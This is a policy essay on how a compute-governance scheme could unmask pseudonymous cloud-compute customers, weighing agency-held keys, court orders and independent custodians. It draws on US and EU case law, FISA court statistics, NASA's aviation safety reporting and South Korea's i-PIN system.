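China's national network identity service is closer in form to a pseudonymous report. A person who chooses to use it gets a "network number" and a digital certificate to show to websites instead of an identity card. Chinese websites have to check users' real identities, which has left copies of people's documents with many private companies. The service began as a pilot in 2023, and its rules took effect on July 15, 2025.

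The Chinese Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025) defines a cyberspace ID as a string of letters and digits that corresponds to a real person but contains no identity information in plain text. A state-built platform issues the ID after checking the person's legal identity documents. Under the 2024 draft, users would register through the ministry's own app with an identity card and a face scan, according to the human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 (2025). Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025) reported that six million people had activated an ID by May 2025.

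Under China's national cyber ID scheme, the state keeps the link between a user's number and name, and government authorities have access to users' identities. Websites see the number or certificate. They may not store the user's real identity, according to CHRD's *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025), and should not ask for further identity details in plain text, according to Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*.

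This protects people from careless or greedy companies but not from the state, and protection from the state is what a compute customer wants from a pseudonym. The service reduces the number of copies of each name in private hands, but that benefit would not carry over to compute, because the provider would still have the name.

A critic quoted by CHRD warns that Chinese authorities could cut a person off from all websites by revoking a network certificate, whereas previously someone banned from one site could still use others. A compute agency could gain similar power if it held every customer's name and could also order any provider to stop service, as Egan and Heim proposed. Their version would at least require a violation of the rules.

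### Unmasking P-417 in an afternoon

On April 10 an intelligence service tells the agency that a Chinese company under US export restrictions has been renting about 10,000 advanced chips since early March. At one o'clock an analyst searches the reports and finds that customer P-417 fits the description. The analyst writes a half-page memo, and the section chief, who assigned the work, signs it at two. At three an engineer from the same section decrypts the name. By half past three all three know who the customer is, and the chief is calling the enforcement office.

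If the tip was right, the agency has done well. But P-417 may belong to an American startup unconnected to the tip, and in that case three officials have learned, and can't unlearn, that the startup is spending about $29 million on a training run. If three other jobs fit the tip equally well, the quickest way to find the right one is to decrypt all four names, which exposes at least three innocent customers.

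The main objection to an agency-held key is that the same body forms the suspicion, approves the unmasking and learns the name. Nobody in this example is corrupt, but the chief wants the case to succeed and has no particular reason to refuse, the engineer works for the chief, and the customer doesn't know there is anything to complain about. If someone in the section had a bad motive, such as wanting to help a friend at a rival company, the procedure would look exactly the same.

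### Separate offices inside the agency

Defenders of an agency-held key reply that an agency can divide these duties among its own staff. In P-417, the analyst would send the memo to a lawyer in the general counsel's office, who does not report to the section chief and gains nothing if the case goes ahead. The lawyer would compare the memo with the statute and ask whether other jobs fit the tip. An engineer in a third office would hold the key. Because the tip names a company, the engineer could decrypt all four names and tell the analyst only which one matched, if any. These steps would add perhaps a day.

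A separate approval office should catch requests based on weak grounds or simple curiosity. It will probably miss a well-written memo based on an invented tip, and it can do little about an order from the Secretary of Commerce, who is in charge of all three offices and answers to the White House. Its approval can also become a formality. FinCEN's unsigned forms are a small example, and they turned up while Congress was paying attention to the bureau. In October 2024, the House Financial Services Committee's *McHenry Requests GAO Audit FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Secure System* (2024) had already accused FinCEN of mismanaging access to its database of bank reports.

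A tamper-evident log makes it harder to hide an unmasking afterwards. Each entry e records the code, the date, the people involved and the stated reason. The system then computes

L_n = H(L_{n−1}, e_n),

where H is a hash function, e_n is the newest entry and L_{n−1} is the result for the entry before it. Every result depends on all the earlier entries, so if someone edits the entry for P-417, that result and all the later ones change. The agency would send the newest result to an outside body such as GAO every evening, and an auditor could later repeat the calculation and compare. The log catches an official who rewrites the record. It misses a decryption that never reached it, which is why the private key should be inside a tamper-resistant device that makes the log entry before it decrypts anything. Even then, the log shows only the reason that somebody gave.

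An inspector general, who investigates a department from within and also reports to Congress, can find out whether that reason was true. For P-417, the inspector general would ask the intelligence service whether it sent the tip. A reviewer who samples one search in twenty misses a single improper search 95% of the time, but compute investigators might unmask only a few dozen customers a year, few enough that an inspector general could read every file.

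An inspector general usually investigates after the agency has already unmasked the customer, and a president can dismiss the inspector general. Complaints will not help much if customers never learn that the agency unmasked them. The Treasury's inspector general takes complaints about the ownership database by email, but the law that required this covers how FinCEN collects reports and whether they are accurate, and does not mention improper searches. A compute statute could require the agency to notify each unmasked customer after a year, unless an investigation was still open.

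Outsiders can use published counts to notice a change in the agency's habits. If it unmasked four customers one year and thirty the next, Congress would want to know why. Outsiders could not tell from the totals that one of the four was a favor to a competitor. Because so few customers would be unmasked, a company that knew it was under suspicion might guess a good deal from a monthly count that rose from zero to one. An annual count would be safer, and it should include the requests that the approval office refused. If the office refuses none for several years, the lawyers are probably not reading the memos closely.

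## The case for the courts

A federal judge gains nothing if the investigation of P-417 succeeds and, unlike a lawyer in the agency's general counsel's office, doesn't ultimately work for the Secretary of Commerce. If the agency needs a judge's order to learn the customer's name, an analyst who wants to help a friend at a rival company has to deceive somebody outside the agency, in a written application that an auditor can check later. With a court order, the custodian also only has to verify one court's digital signature and doesn't have to decide whether the agency's suspicion is reasonable.

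All this requires the court only to authorize the unmasking. Courts have little experience with storing the key. Police carry out the search warrants that judges sign, and banks produce court-ordered records from their own files. Federal investigators do bring their wiretap recordings to a judge for sealing, but the judge can then order someone else to store them. Concordium, a blockchain that requires a court order before anyone reveals a user's identity, also leaves the keys with bodies other than courts.

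A court that stored the key would have to run secure hardware for years, and hackers have already broken into the US federal courts' filing system. The court would also carry out the unmaskings it approved, so a clerk with access to the key could decrypt a name without an order, and there would be no outside custodian to refuse.

### What US law requires for a name

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. To search for evidence of a crime, the government usually needs a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the evidence is there. These rules apply only if obtaining the information counts as a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose their constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court traced the doctrine to two cases. In 1976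 the Court held that a depositor had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips held by the bank, and in 1979 it held the same for the numbers a telephone customer had dialed.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's cell phone location records without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that this was a search. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Takes Fourth Amendment Case about Cell Phone Location Data* (2018) explains that police now need a warrant for such records in most circumstances, and that a lesser court order under the Stored Communications Act is not enough. The Court reasoned that location records reveal far more than deposit slips do, and that people don't really choose to share them because they can hardly live without a phone.

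In June 2026 *Chatrie* extended this protection to as little as two hours of location data. The case is also the closest that American courts have come to judging a pseudonymous report. Police in Virginia looking for a bank robber got a warrant for Google's location records. Google first gave them data without names for 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the bank. The police picked nine for a closer look, still without names, and then three to identify. One was Okello Chatrie, who was later convicted. The other two apparently had nothing to do with the robbery, according to Lawfare.

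The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Chatrie argues that the warrant let the police, not the magistrate, decide whose names to reveal, and the Court observed that it contained very little about how they would choose. A compute statute could avoid this dispute by requiring the judge to approve each code the agency wants to unmask, because a single approval at the start of an investigation would leave the choice to the analysts.

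*Chatrie* probably gives little protection to the customer behind P-417. The Court was protecting a detailed record of a person's movements. A company's name in a billing file is much more like a deposit slip, because the provider made the record for its own business and the customer supplied the name when it signed the contract. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, questions the Court's distinction because banks and telephones were also indispensable in the 1970s. The Court may narrow the doctrine again, but companies that rent 10,000 chips seem unlikely to be the first to benefit.

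Congress has added its own conditions in section 2703 of the Stored Communications Act. For the providers it covers, the section in practice works like this:

| Type of demand | What the government must show | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | The record is relevant to an authorized investigation | The agency or a prosecutor, with a judge involved only if somebody objects | Name, address, means of payment, length and type of service, connection times, IP addresses |
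| Section 2703(d) order | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | A judge | Other records about the customer, but not stored files |
| Warrant | Probable cause | A judge | Stored files |

An investigator therefore needs only a subpoena to get a name, and the Commerce Department can issue its own when it enforces export controls. The FBI can also demand names from communications companies with a national security letter, which a senior FBI official signs without a judge's approval. The Department of Justice (2026) counted 7,680 such requests in 2025 for basic subscriber information only, covering 1,690 people. If Congress required a judge's order to decrypt the name attached to P-417 but left these powers alone, an investigator could still demand the name from the provider's billing department without going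 to a judge.

The standard of proof matters when the evidence is thin. If four jobs fit the tip about the Chinese company equally well, each has about a 25% chance of being the right one. All four names are relevant, so a subpoena would cover them, and a judge applying the 2703(d) standard might well approve disclosing all four. Under probable cause, the judge could decide that 25% is too low and tell the agency to narrow the list first, or could allow the decryption on condition that only a matching name is revealed. The ruling is hard to predict because courts have refused to turn "fair probability" into a number.

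### The hotel's right to object

Providers have a constitutional right of their own. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest information for 90 days and show it to any police officer on demand. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the city punished hotels for refusing "without affording them any opportunity for precompliance review", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015). Precompliance review lets a neutral official consider the demand before the business has to obey or be penalized.

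The review can be quick and undemanding. JD Supra's *Hotels Need Not Provide Guest Registry* explains that if a hotel turns an officer away, the officer can write an administrative subpoena on the spot, and the hotel can then hand over the register or contest the subpoena. A compute agency could work the same way, and most of its demands would never reach a judge.

*Patel* also has an exception for closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, whose owners must accept inspections without this kind of review. Sotomayor found that hotels did not pose the "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" that would put them in this group. The government would certainly argue that selling compute for frontier AI does pose such a risk, and it might win.

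The right in *Patel* belongs to the hotel, not the guest. A provider that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator can hand over the customer's name. If the agency already has the name in encrypted form, it doesn't need to ask the provider. The customer would struggle to base a right to a judge's review on either *Patel* or *Carpenter*, so Congress would have to create one. Congress has already required local police to get a court's authorization before searching FinCEN's ownership database.

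### Names and encrypted files

*Compute Monitoring* (Lisa Lu, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025) applies these doctrines to cloud compute. Lu distinguishes transactional data, which includes the customer's identity, payment details and the amount of compute used, from content, such as training data and models. She expects the third-party doctrine to leave transactional data without Fourth Amendment protection, because providers use it for routine business. Content the customer has encrypted would probably keep its protection, because the customer took deliberate steps to hide it, sometimes even from the provider.

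Lu's analysis implies that the government could constitutionally require providers to report P-417 with the customer's name in plain text. Lu also thinks this requirement would survive a free speech challenge, because a name is a plain fact the provider already has on file. The judge in a pseudonymous scheme is thus a safeguard that Congress may add or leave out. *Chatrie*, which came out after Lu's article, strengthens the argument for protecting content but does not obviously change the position of names.

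Lu's argument depends on the customer having encrypted the data. The name attached to P-417 is encrypted too, but by the provider, which knows the name and is following the government's instructions. A court would probably treat that encryption as part of the reporting system. The customer would have a better argument if the statute itself promised that nobody could read the name without an order.

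As a result, investigators may need no warrant to learn who is behind P-417, even though they might need one to find out what the customer is training. Lu warns that if the government makes a provider search customers' data, courts may treat the provider as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search. Reporting what the provider already knows carries much less of that risk. An agency that wanted to rule out an innocent explanation before unmasking the customer should therefore ask about chip usage and avoid the training data.

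Lu also argues that forcing providers to write decryption tools would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. No court fully resolved this question in Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone, because the FBI got into the phone another way. An unmasking scheme mostly avoids the problem because the provider only has to encrypt a name, and the custodian does the decrypting.

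### Who counts as independent in Europe

European judges have considered more closely who may approve access. In *H.K. v Prokuratuur* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman convicted in Estonia of theft and other offenses, partly based on her phone records. Prosecutors had approved the police requests for those records. Estonian law required prosecutors to look for evidence both for and against the suspect, and the government argued that this made them impartial enough.

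The Court disagreed, and held that whoever reviews such a request must be separate from the authority making it, have no part in the investigation, and be neutral between the suspect and the state. A prosecutor who directs the investigation and may later argue the case at trial cannot meet this test, however conscientious. The Court added that later review by a trial court doesn't make up for the lack of prior review, because by then the authorities have already seen the records.

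Under this standard, the section chief in the P-417 example could not approve the unmasking. The general counsel's lawyer probably couldn't either, despite having no role in the investigation, because the lawyer belongs to the authority that wants the name. The Court does accept an independent administrative body in place of a judge, if that body is free from outside influence.

Three years later, in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-470/21, 2024), the Court decided when authorities can act without prior review. A French agency, Hadopi, received the IP addresses of people suspected of sharing copyrighted files and asked internet companies for their names. It sent a first warning, then a second if the person continued, and after a third offense it could refer the case to prosecutors. The Court allowed Hadopi to obtain names for the warnings without review by a judge or other independent body, as long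 as the internet companies kept the identity data strictly separate from other records that could reveal a person's private life.

The rule changes at the third stage, when the agency could combine the person's name with the titles of several works they had shared. Because that might reveal political opinions or sexual orientation, an independent reviewer must approve the step beforehand, and the review may not be fully automated. The need for review therefore depends on what the authorities learn by combining the name with the information they already have.

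P-417 comes with the size and dates of the job, so learning the name would immediately reveal a business plan. This looks more like Hadopi's third stage than its first. But both judgments interpret EU rules for phone and internet companies and concern people's private lives. A company that rents out chips may not fall under those rules, and a corporate customer has a weaker claim to a private life. The judgments are more useful to a legislator designing a scheme than to a customer trying to block an unmasking.

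Britain requires two approvals for its most intrusive powers, such as interception and hacking by the intelligence agencies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister first decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews the decision, and the warrant normally takes effect only if the commissioner agrees. The Act requires commissioners to apply the principles that courts use when reviewing government decisions, so critics worried that they would check only whether the minister had acted rationally. But the Act also requires commissioners to take enough care to meet its privacy duties.

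For P-417, the Secretary of Commerce would sign the request and a judge would then review it. A politician would answer publicly for the number of unmaskings, and an improper one would need approval from two people in different branches of government. However, double approval would not stop a Secretary from protecting a favored company by never making a request. Britain itself doesn't require double approval for names. When police want to know who is behind an account, an official under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner usually decides, without a minister.

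### Whether judges really check

The best-known test of secret judicial approval is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose eleven judges hear government applications to watch suspected spies and terrorists. Critics call it a rubber stamp, but whether the official figures support them depends on who does the counting.

The Department of Justice reports that it filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025, 250 of which involved electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250 and modified the proposed orders in eight, or about 3%. But the government has to submit a proposed version at least seven days before it wants the court to consider the matter, and the judges can raise objections at that stage. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes the courts' own statistics, bases its count on the proposed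 versions and treats an application as denied if the government drops it after hearing that the court would not approve it.

| Court administrators' count of surveillance and search applications | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Share modified or denied | 26% | 39% |

The two counts differ most for business records, the category most like a provider's customer files. There were only three applications in 2025. The Justice Department counted none as changed by the court, while the administrators counted all three.

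Judge James Boasberg, who has served on the FISA court, rejects the "rubber stamp" label. In Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*, he says that about 20% of applications are modified and gives examples of judges' questions, such as how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a computer. The Administrative Office counts a new reporting requirement or a shorter time limit as a modification, so not every modification means that the judge found a serious problem. But its count leaves out cases where the government added facts to its application after questions from the court.

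Even if the count were perfect, a high approval rate could have two explanations. Suppose the compute agency has 40 possible unmaskings in a year. In one case, its lawyers drop the 30 weakest because they know a demanding judge will read every application, and they win approval for the other ten. In the other, they send all 40 to a judge who approves everything. The approval rate is 100% in both cases, but the court prevented 30 unmaskings in the first and none in the second. The agency could help outsiders tell these cases apart by publishing the number of requests its lawyers dropped.

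Later audits are more informative. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined four applications for surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and found 17 significant errors or omissions. Judges had approved all four applications, with no way of knowing that the FBI had left out information that weakened its case. A judge who sees only the agency's file is no better placed than the agency's own lawyers to notice that it is false or incomplete.

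### Deciding without the customer

The customer is most likely to notice that the story is wrong. If P-417 is an American startup, it can show within an hour that it isn't the Chinese company in the tip. But the agency can't invite it to the hearing without knowing who it is, and if the suspicion is correct, the invitation would warn the target.

*Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) offers a partial solution. It addresses cases in which a court forbids a cloud provider to tell a customer about a government demand. Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, proposes a Data Proxy Act under which the customer would name a trusted, independent third party in its contract. A provider that received a demand with a gag order could ask the court for permission to tell this "data proxy". The court would agree if it found it more likely than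 not that the proxy was trustworthy, would obey the gag order and would not improperly alert the customer. The proxy could then assert the customer's legal rights, including in court.

A proxy who knows that P-417 is a startup in Ohio could tell the judge that the tip doesn't fit, without revealing the name. This should work well for mistaken identity. It would help less if the answer depended on facts only the customer knew, because the proxy couldn't ask the customer.

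Kris's proposal starts with a demand to the provider, so it would need adapting for a scheme in which an outside custodian decrypts the name without telling the provider. The report could include the proxy's contact details, and the court would notify the proxy directly. But if a proxy represented only one or two large AI companies, its name would reveal the customer. Either a few large firms would each have to represent many customers, or the proxy's details would need encrypting too. Direct notice from the court would also fix a problem in Kris's proposal, which lets the provider decide whether to ask the court. A provider that competes with its customer might not bother.

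A standing public advocate, who argues against every unmasking, would be simpler. The advocate wouldn't know the customer's name but could question the agency's evidence and point out other computing jobs that would fit it. The surveillance court already appoints outside advisers. In 2024, a year with 352 applications, the Administrative Office counted seven appointments of five people, including Kris. The law requires an adviser mainly when an application raises a new or significant legal question, but most unmaskings would depend on facts. With only a few dozen cases a year, a compute court could hear an advocate in all of them.

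### When there is no time for a hearing

A judge takes longer to approve a request than a section chief does. If the agency received its tip about P-417 on April 10 and had to submit a draft application a week ahead, as the surveillance court requires, it could have the customer's name around April 17, twelve days before the job ends. That is fast enough for most investigations, but it would be too slow if the customer were about to use the model in an attack.

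In urgent cases, the usual approach is to act first and go to the judge afterwards. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court noted that its decision does not rule out a warrantless search when the need is urgent enough. In an emergency, the US Attorney General can authorize foreign intelligence surveillance immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. Britain gives its judicial commissioners until the end of the third working day to review an urgent authorization. *Prokuratuur* also allows later review in urgent cases, provided that it follows shortly.

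Review by a judge after the fact works better for emergency wiretaps than for unmasking customers in an emergency. The government can stop listening and destroy the recordings if a judge rejects a wiretap, but officials who have unmasked a customer will still know who it is after a judge rejects the unmasking. The judge can forbid them to use or share the name, which helps, but the ban is difficult to enforce.

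A compute statute could therefore make the emergency route narrow. The agency should have to explain why pausing P-417 under its code isn't enough. A judge on call could handle many of the remaining cases, since federal judges can already issue warrants by telephone. The statute could also require the agency to report every emergency unmasking to Congress, so that the exception did not become the normal procedure.

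### Judges who do not know the technology

An application to unmask customer P-417 might claim that the customer's chip activity looks like the training of a large model. Few judges could tell whether this was right. The agency's expert would be the only expert at the hearing, and a judge who can't evaluate the claim may defer to the agency.

The statute can reduce the problem by giving the judge easier questions to answer than how dangerous the model is. For P-417, the judge could ask where the tip came from, how many other jobs fit it, and whether the agency has already questioned the provider without asking for the customer's name. Judges ask similar questions about ordinary warrants. A claim about chip activity should come with an error rate.

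Some applications will still depend on technical judgment. Britain's commissioners can consult a technology advisory panel, and the US surveillance court can appoint advisers with technical expertise. Sending every compute case to the same few judges would also let them gain experience. Finding independent experts may be harder. Most people who understand training runs on 10,000 chips have worked for the companies that rent out or sell the chips, so the judge would have to check an expert's past employers and investments before sharing the file.

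## The case for an independent custodian

An independent custodian has no power to punish the customer behind P-417 and no computing to sell. It holds the private key and releases a name only under conditions the statute sets, such as a judge's signed order for that one code. The agency keeps the encrypted reports. When it wants a name, it sends the custodian the code, the encrypted name and the order. The custodian refuses if the signature is false or the order doesn't cover that code.

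Congress could also let the custodian judge whether the agency's suspicion is strong enough, since European law accepts an independent administrative body in place of a judge. This would avoid a hearing, but the custodian would then be approving its own decryptions, and it would have more decisions to get wrong than if it only checked orders.

An independent custodian keeps requests secret from the provider and stops the agency from reading names on its own. But the best argument for one is that people are more honest with a body that can't use what they say against them.

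Suppose an honest AI company thinks a leak of its plans would cost it $5 million (the figures here are invented). If it puts the chance of an unjustified leak at 10%, renting under its own name has an expected cost of $500,000, and it might prefer to spend $200,000 on a shell company and a lawyer. If a trusted custodian cuts the chance to 1%, the expected cost falls to $50,000 and the company will probably rent under its own name. A company that is evading export controls expects a lawful unmasking, so it will hide no matter who holds the key. Investigators would still benefit from the custodian, because they would have fewer innocent shell companies to look into.

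### Why pilots report to NASA

The best precedent comes from aviation. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way of telling pilots at other airlines.

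The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such near misses. It started its own reporting program in 1975, but because the FAA can suspend a pilot's license, it was awkward for pilots to report their mistakes to it. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no enforcement role, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 15, 1976. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes the arrangement as a buffer between those who report lapses and those who police aviation, and says it met with skepticism at first.

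People who file reports also get some protection from penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for someone who filed a report within 10 days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years.

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports, and it now generally gets over 10,000 a month. It has used them to send more than 8,150 alerts to organizations that could fix a hazard. In a 2026 review of business aviation, ACSF, an air charter safety group, argues that crews are more willing to disclose their own errors when a report can't lead to enforcement. That is plausible, but the review doesn't test it. Nobody knows what the same pilots would have told the FAA, and some of them surely file to get the waiver.

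A compute scheme could put an independent body between customers and the government, as NASA's aviation safety reporting program does for people who report incidents, but it could not copy the program's waiver of penalties. Linda Connell, who directed the program for many years, told InvestigateWest that frank disclosure was a good trade for the lack of prosecution. An agency looking for a company under export restrictions can't offer to waive penalties in return for the company's real name.

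### What NASA does with the names

Each report comes with an identification strip, which carries the reporter's name and contact details. A safety analyst reads the report and may call the reporter with questions. The analyst also removes any details in the text that could identify the people or companies involved. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. The reporter needs the strip as proof of filing.

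The program excludes accidents and crimes. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it, with the reporter's name, to the Justice Department and the FAA. It sends reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. NASA therefore unmasks some reporters, on conditions the FAA published in advance, but it decides whether to do so when the report arrives, while it still has the identification strip.

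When the total had passed 1.4 million reports, NASA stated that the program had never breached a reporter's identity. This is an excellent record, although it is NASA's own account, and NASA achieved it mainly by deleting names. If a strip stays in the office for a week on average, which is an assumption, NASA holds about 2,300 names at any moment, or one in a thousand of all the people who have ever filed, and a burglary would expose only those.

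An unmasking custodian can't delete its names this way, because suspicion may arise long after the report. The tip about P-417 came on the job's forty-first day, and an export investigation could start years later. If providers filed 200 reports a year and the statute required each name to stay recoverable for five years, the custodian's key would open 1,000 names at any time, covering everyone reported in the previous five years. Although that is fewer names than NASA's, a thief who got the key could read all of them.

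The two systems also have different purposes. NASA (2021) describes a focus on "WHY" not "WHO", and says that the program is not a system for accountability or enforcement. A custodian's purpose is to identify compute customers. Pilots also choose to report on themselves, while a provider would have to report on its customer. NASA's success is good evidence that a body without enforcement powers can win the trust of the people who report to it, but much weaker evidence that such a body could keep names safe for years.

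### South Korea's private identity agencies

South Korea has longer experience with custodians that keep the link. Every South Korean has a 13-digit resident registration number, which until 2017 was almost impossible to change. Websites used to demand it from anyone opening an account, and hackers stole millions of the numbers. The government responded with the i-PIN (Internet Personal Identification Number). A user gives the resident number to an approved agency, which checks the person's identity and issues a username and password. When the user signs up to a website, the agency confirms the user's identity, and the website never receives the resident number.

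Private companies began issuing i-PINs in 2005. In 2008 the government added a public i-PIN, run by an institute under the interior ministry. Chung Choong-sik (2021) writes in *본인확인 수단의 변천 과정 분석*, a history of Korean identity checks, that few websites accepted i-PINs at first because the government only recommended them. By the end of 2013 about 14.5 million people had an i-PIN, and the private companies had issued 82% of them.

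In 2015 attackers obtained 750,000 false i-PINs. According to *A Study of the Improvement Method of I-pin Mass Illegal Issue Accident* (Lee and Ahn, 2015), the fraud ran from 12:30 a.m. on February 28 until 9 a.m. on March 2, an average of nearly four false credentials a second. The attackers used about 2,000 Korean internet addresses, an average of 375 i-PINs for each, and nobody was watching for such a pattern. They used about 170,000 of the i-PINs on gaming sites, where accounts and virtual goods can be turned into money. The ministry announced the fraud on March 5 and deleted the false credentials. YTN, a Korean broadcaster, reported no financial damage.

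The attackers exploited a flaw in the software that issued the credentials. They skipped the identity check by changing the values that a user's computer sends to the server, a method Lee and Ahn call parameter tampering. All the false i-PINs were linked to the same digital certificate and password.

The fraud targeted the public i-PIN, so it is not evidence against private custodians. Lee and Ahn say that the private agencies had kept improving their security while the public issuer had not. In response, the government planned to add protections that the private agencies already used, including a second password. Criminals had fooled the private agencies too, but on a smaller scale. In a case that came to light in 2014, a gang infected people's phones, intercepted the codes the agencies texted them, and obtained about 600 i-PINs in the victims' names. The size of an earlier case is less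 clear. The Korea Times (2010) reported that police were investigating nearly 13,000 fake i-PINs, while Lee and Ahn's comparison lists only about ten for that year.

These criminals created false identities and did not unmask anyone. The failure was in the first identity check, and a provider negotiating a $29 million contract can check a customer far more carefully than a website can. The software flaw is more relevant, because a custodian would be open to the same kind of attack if its computer accepted an "order approved" message from the agency without checking the judge's signature itself.

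The private agencies have a different weakness, because they earn money from each check. Kim (2019), in *A Study on Improvement of Personal Identity Proofing Service(PIPS)*, estimated that i-PIN agencies and phone companies together ran 1.3 billion checks in 2018. These brought in 39 billion won, at about 30 won each. Each check gave the website the user's name, date of birth and sex, along with a code that was the same on every site, whether or not the website needed all of it. The business had developed around disclosing information, and users could not choose how much was disclosed.

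### What independence would require

A custodian can be independent by statute and still depend on the agency for its budget. The NASA program handles this by splitting the funding, with the FAA paying for most of the program and NASA paying for the director. NASA (2016) says this arrangement assures independence and confidentiality, but the protection is only partial. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that in June 2025 some people worried about cuts, although AOPA had been told that the review prompting those worries was routine.

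A levy on large jobs would be safer than a yearly grant from the agency. At 0.1% of a job's price, P-417 would pay $29,000, and a hundred such jobs a year would raise $2.9 million. The custodian should collect the levy when a provider files a report. If it instead charged for each unmasking, as the Korean agencies charge for each check, it would have a reason to approve more.

Three kinds of organization could serve as the custodian. A law firm could too, but it would be better suited to holding one share of a divided key.

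| Question | Public body | Nonprofit | Commercial escrow firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head? | The president or a panel, under the statute | Its own board | Its owners |
| Who pays? | Congress, or a levy set by Congress | A levy, perhaps with donors | A levy, alongside its other customers |
| Who can dismiss the head? | Possibly the president, whatever the statute says | The board | The owners |
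| Who audits it? | GAO and an inspector general | An auditor named in the statute | An auditor named in its license |
| Who pays for a leak? | The taxpayer, if Congress allows claims | Its insurer, with few assets behind it | The firm or its insurer, usually up to a cap |
| What if it closes or is sold? | Congress names a successor | It can run out of money or merge | It can go bankrupt or be bought |

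If the custodian is a nonprofit, how its board is appointed matters most. Few experts have no ties to the industry, so a board that picks its own successors could come to favor providers or their customers. Congress could reserve seats for court appointees and bar anyone with a recent financial interest in a provider or its customers. It could apply the same rules to the panel that appoints the head of a public body.

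Liability is harder. A leak about P-417 could cost the customer far more than the $29,000 levy. An escrow firm will normally want to cap its liability at some multiple of its fees. A federal custodian might owe nothing, because the Privacy Act lets individuals, but not companies, sue over the misuse of their records. The statute would need to create a right to compensation and a fund to pay it. It should also make leaking a name a crime, since the existing law on leaking business secrets is aimed at federal employees and might not cover a private custodian's staff.

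Auditors should test the custodian's defenses as well as its paperwork. South Korea's regulator approves private agencies only if they score at least 800 out of 1,000 and pass certain essential points. According to the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA)'s 2025 briefing for applicants, inspectors spend five days on site, and the regulator can later suspend an agency for up to six months or revoke its approval. Periodic audits also include mock break-ins, according to KISA's 2026 briefing on them. Suspending the only compute custodian would leave nobody to unmask a customer, so the statute would have to name a replacement in advance.

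South Korea has also closed a custodian. After the 2015 fraud, people gave up their i-PINs, and the government decided to wind down the public service. Kim reports that the service stopped accepting new users in October 2018. I-PINs issued online worked for another year, and those issued in person worked until October 2021. The government moved users to the private agencies.

A compute custodian could close in a similar way. The successor generates a new pair of keys, and providers use its public key, pk′, for new reports. For each old report, the old custodian's hardware decrypts the name and immediately encrypts it again:

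c′ = Enc(pk′, Dec(sk, c), r′),

where c is the old encrypted name, sk is the old private key and r′ is a fresh random number. If this happens inside a tamper-resistant device, no employee sees the names. The old custodian then destroys sk and every backup, because anyone who kept a copy of the old reports could still read them with it.

A sale of the escrow firm needs the same procedure, starting before the deal closes. Otherwise a cloud provider could buy the firm and get the key that unmasks its rivals' customers. This is a strong reason to prefer a public body, which nobody can buy, but deciding where in government to put it is awkward. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has the expertise and does not enforce export controls, but it is part of the Commerce Department, so it answers to the same Secretary as the agency that wants the names.

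### A small body with a valuable key

The obvious objection to a body that only guards valuable names is that foreign intelligence services would know where to look. A levy of $2.9 million might pay for ten people and some equipment, while a large cloud provider employs thousands of security staff. NASA's program is also small, with 28 staff according to AOPA, but they work inside a much larger agency and don't have to keep the names.

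The custodian doesn't have to store the names either. If the agency keeps the encrypted reports and the custodian keeps only the key, a thief has to break into both. The Korea Internet & Security Agency similarly advises its private agencies not to store the codes that identify users across websites in the same system as resident numbers, because a leak of both could force the country to replace every code.

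With only a few dozen unmaskings a year, the custodian can also keep the key on a device with no network connection, so a remote attacker has no direct way to reach it. Two employees would carry each request to the device. This takes perhaps an hour per request, which is manageable at that volume but would be impractical for a Korean identity agency answering millions of requests a day.

The remaining danger is the custodian's own employees. *Safety Improvement Methods of Personal Identification Services using the i-Pin* (Kim, 2017) warns that an authorized insider could leak the secret keys that Korean agencies use to calculate users' codes, and recommends keeping the keys in dedicated hardware with stricter access controls. A compute custodian could also program that hardware to check the judge's signature before decrypting anything, so that a bribed employee could not unmask P-417 without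 a valid order. This protection works only if whoever set up the hardware did not copy the key and the manufacturer did not leave a flaw in the hardware.

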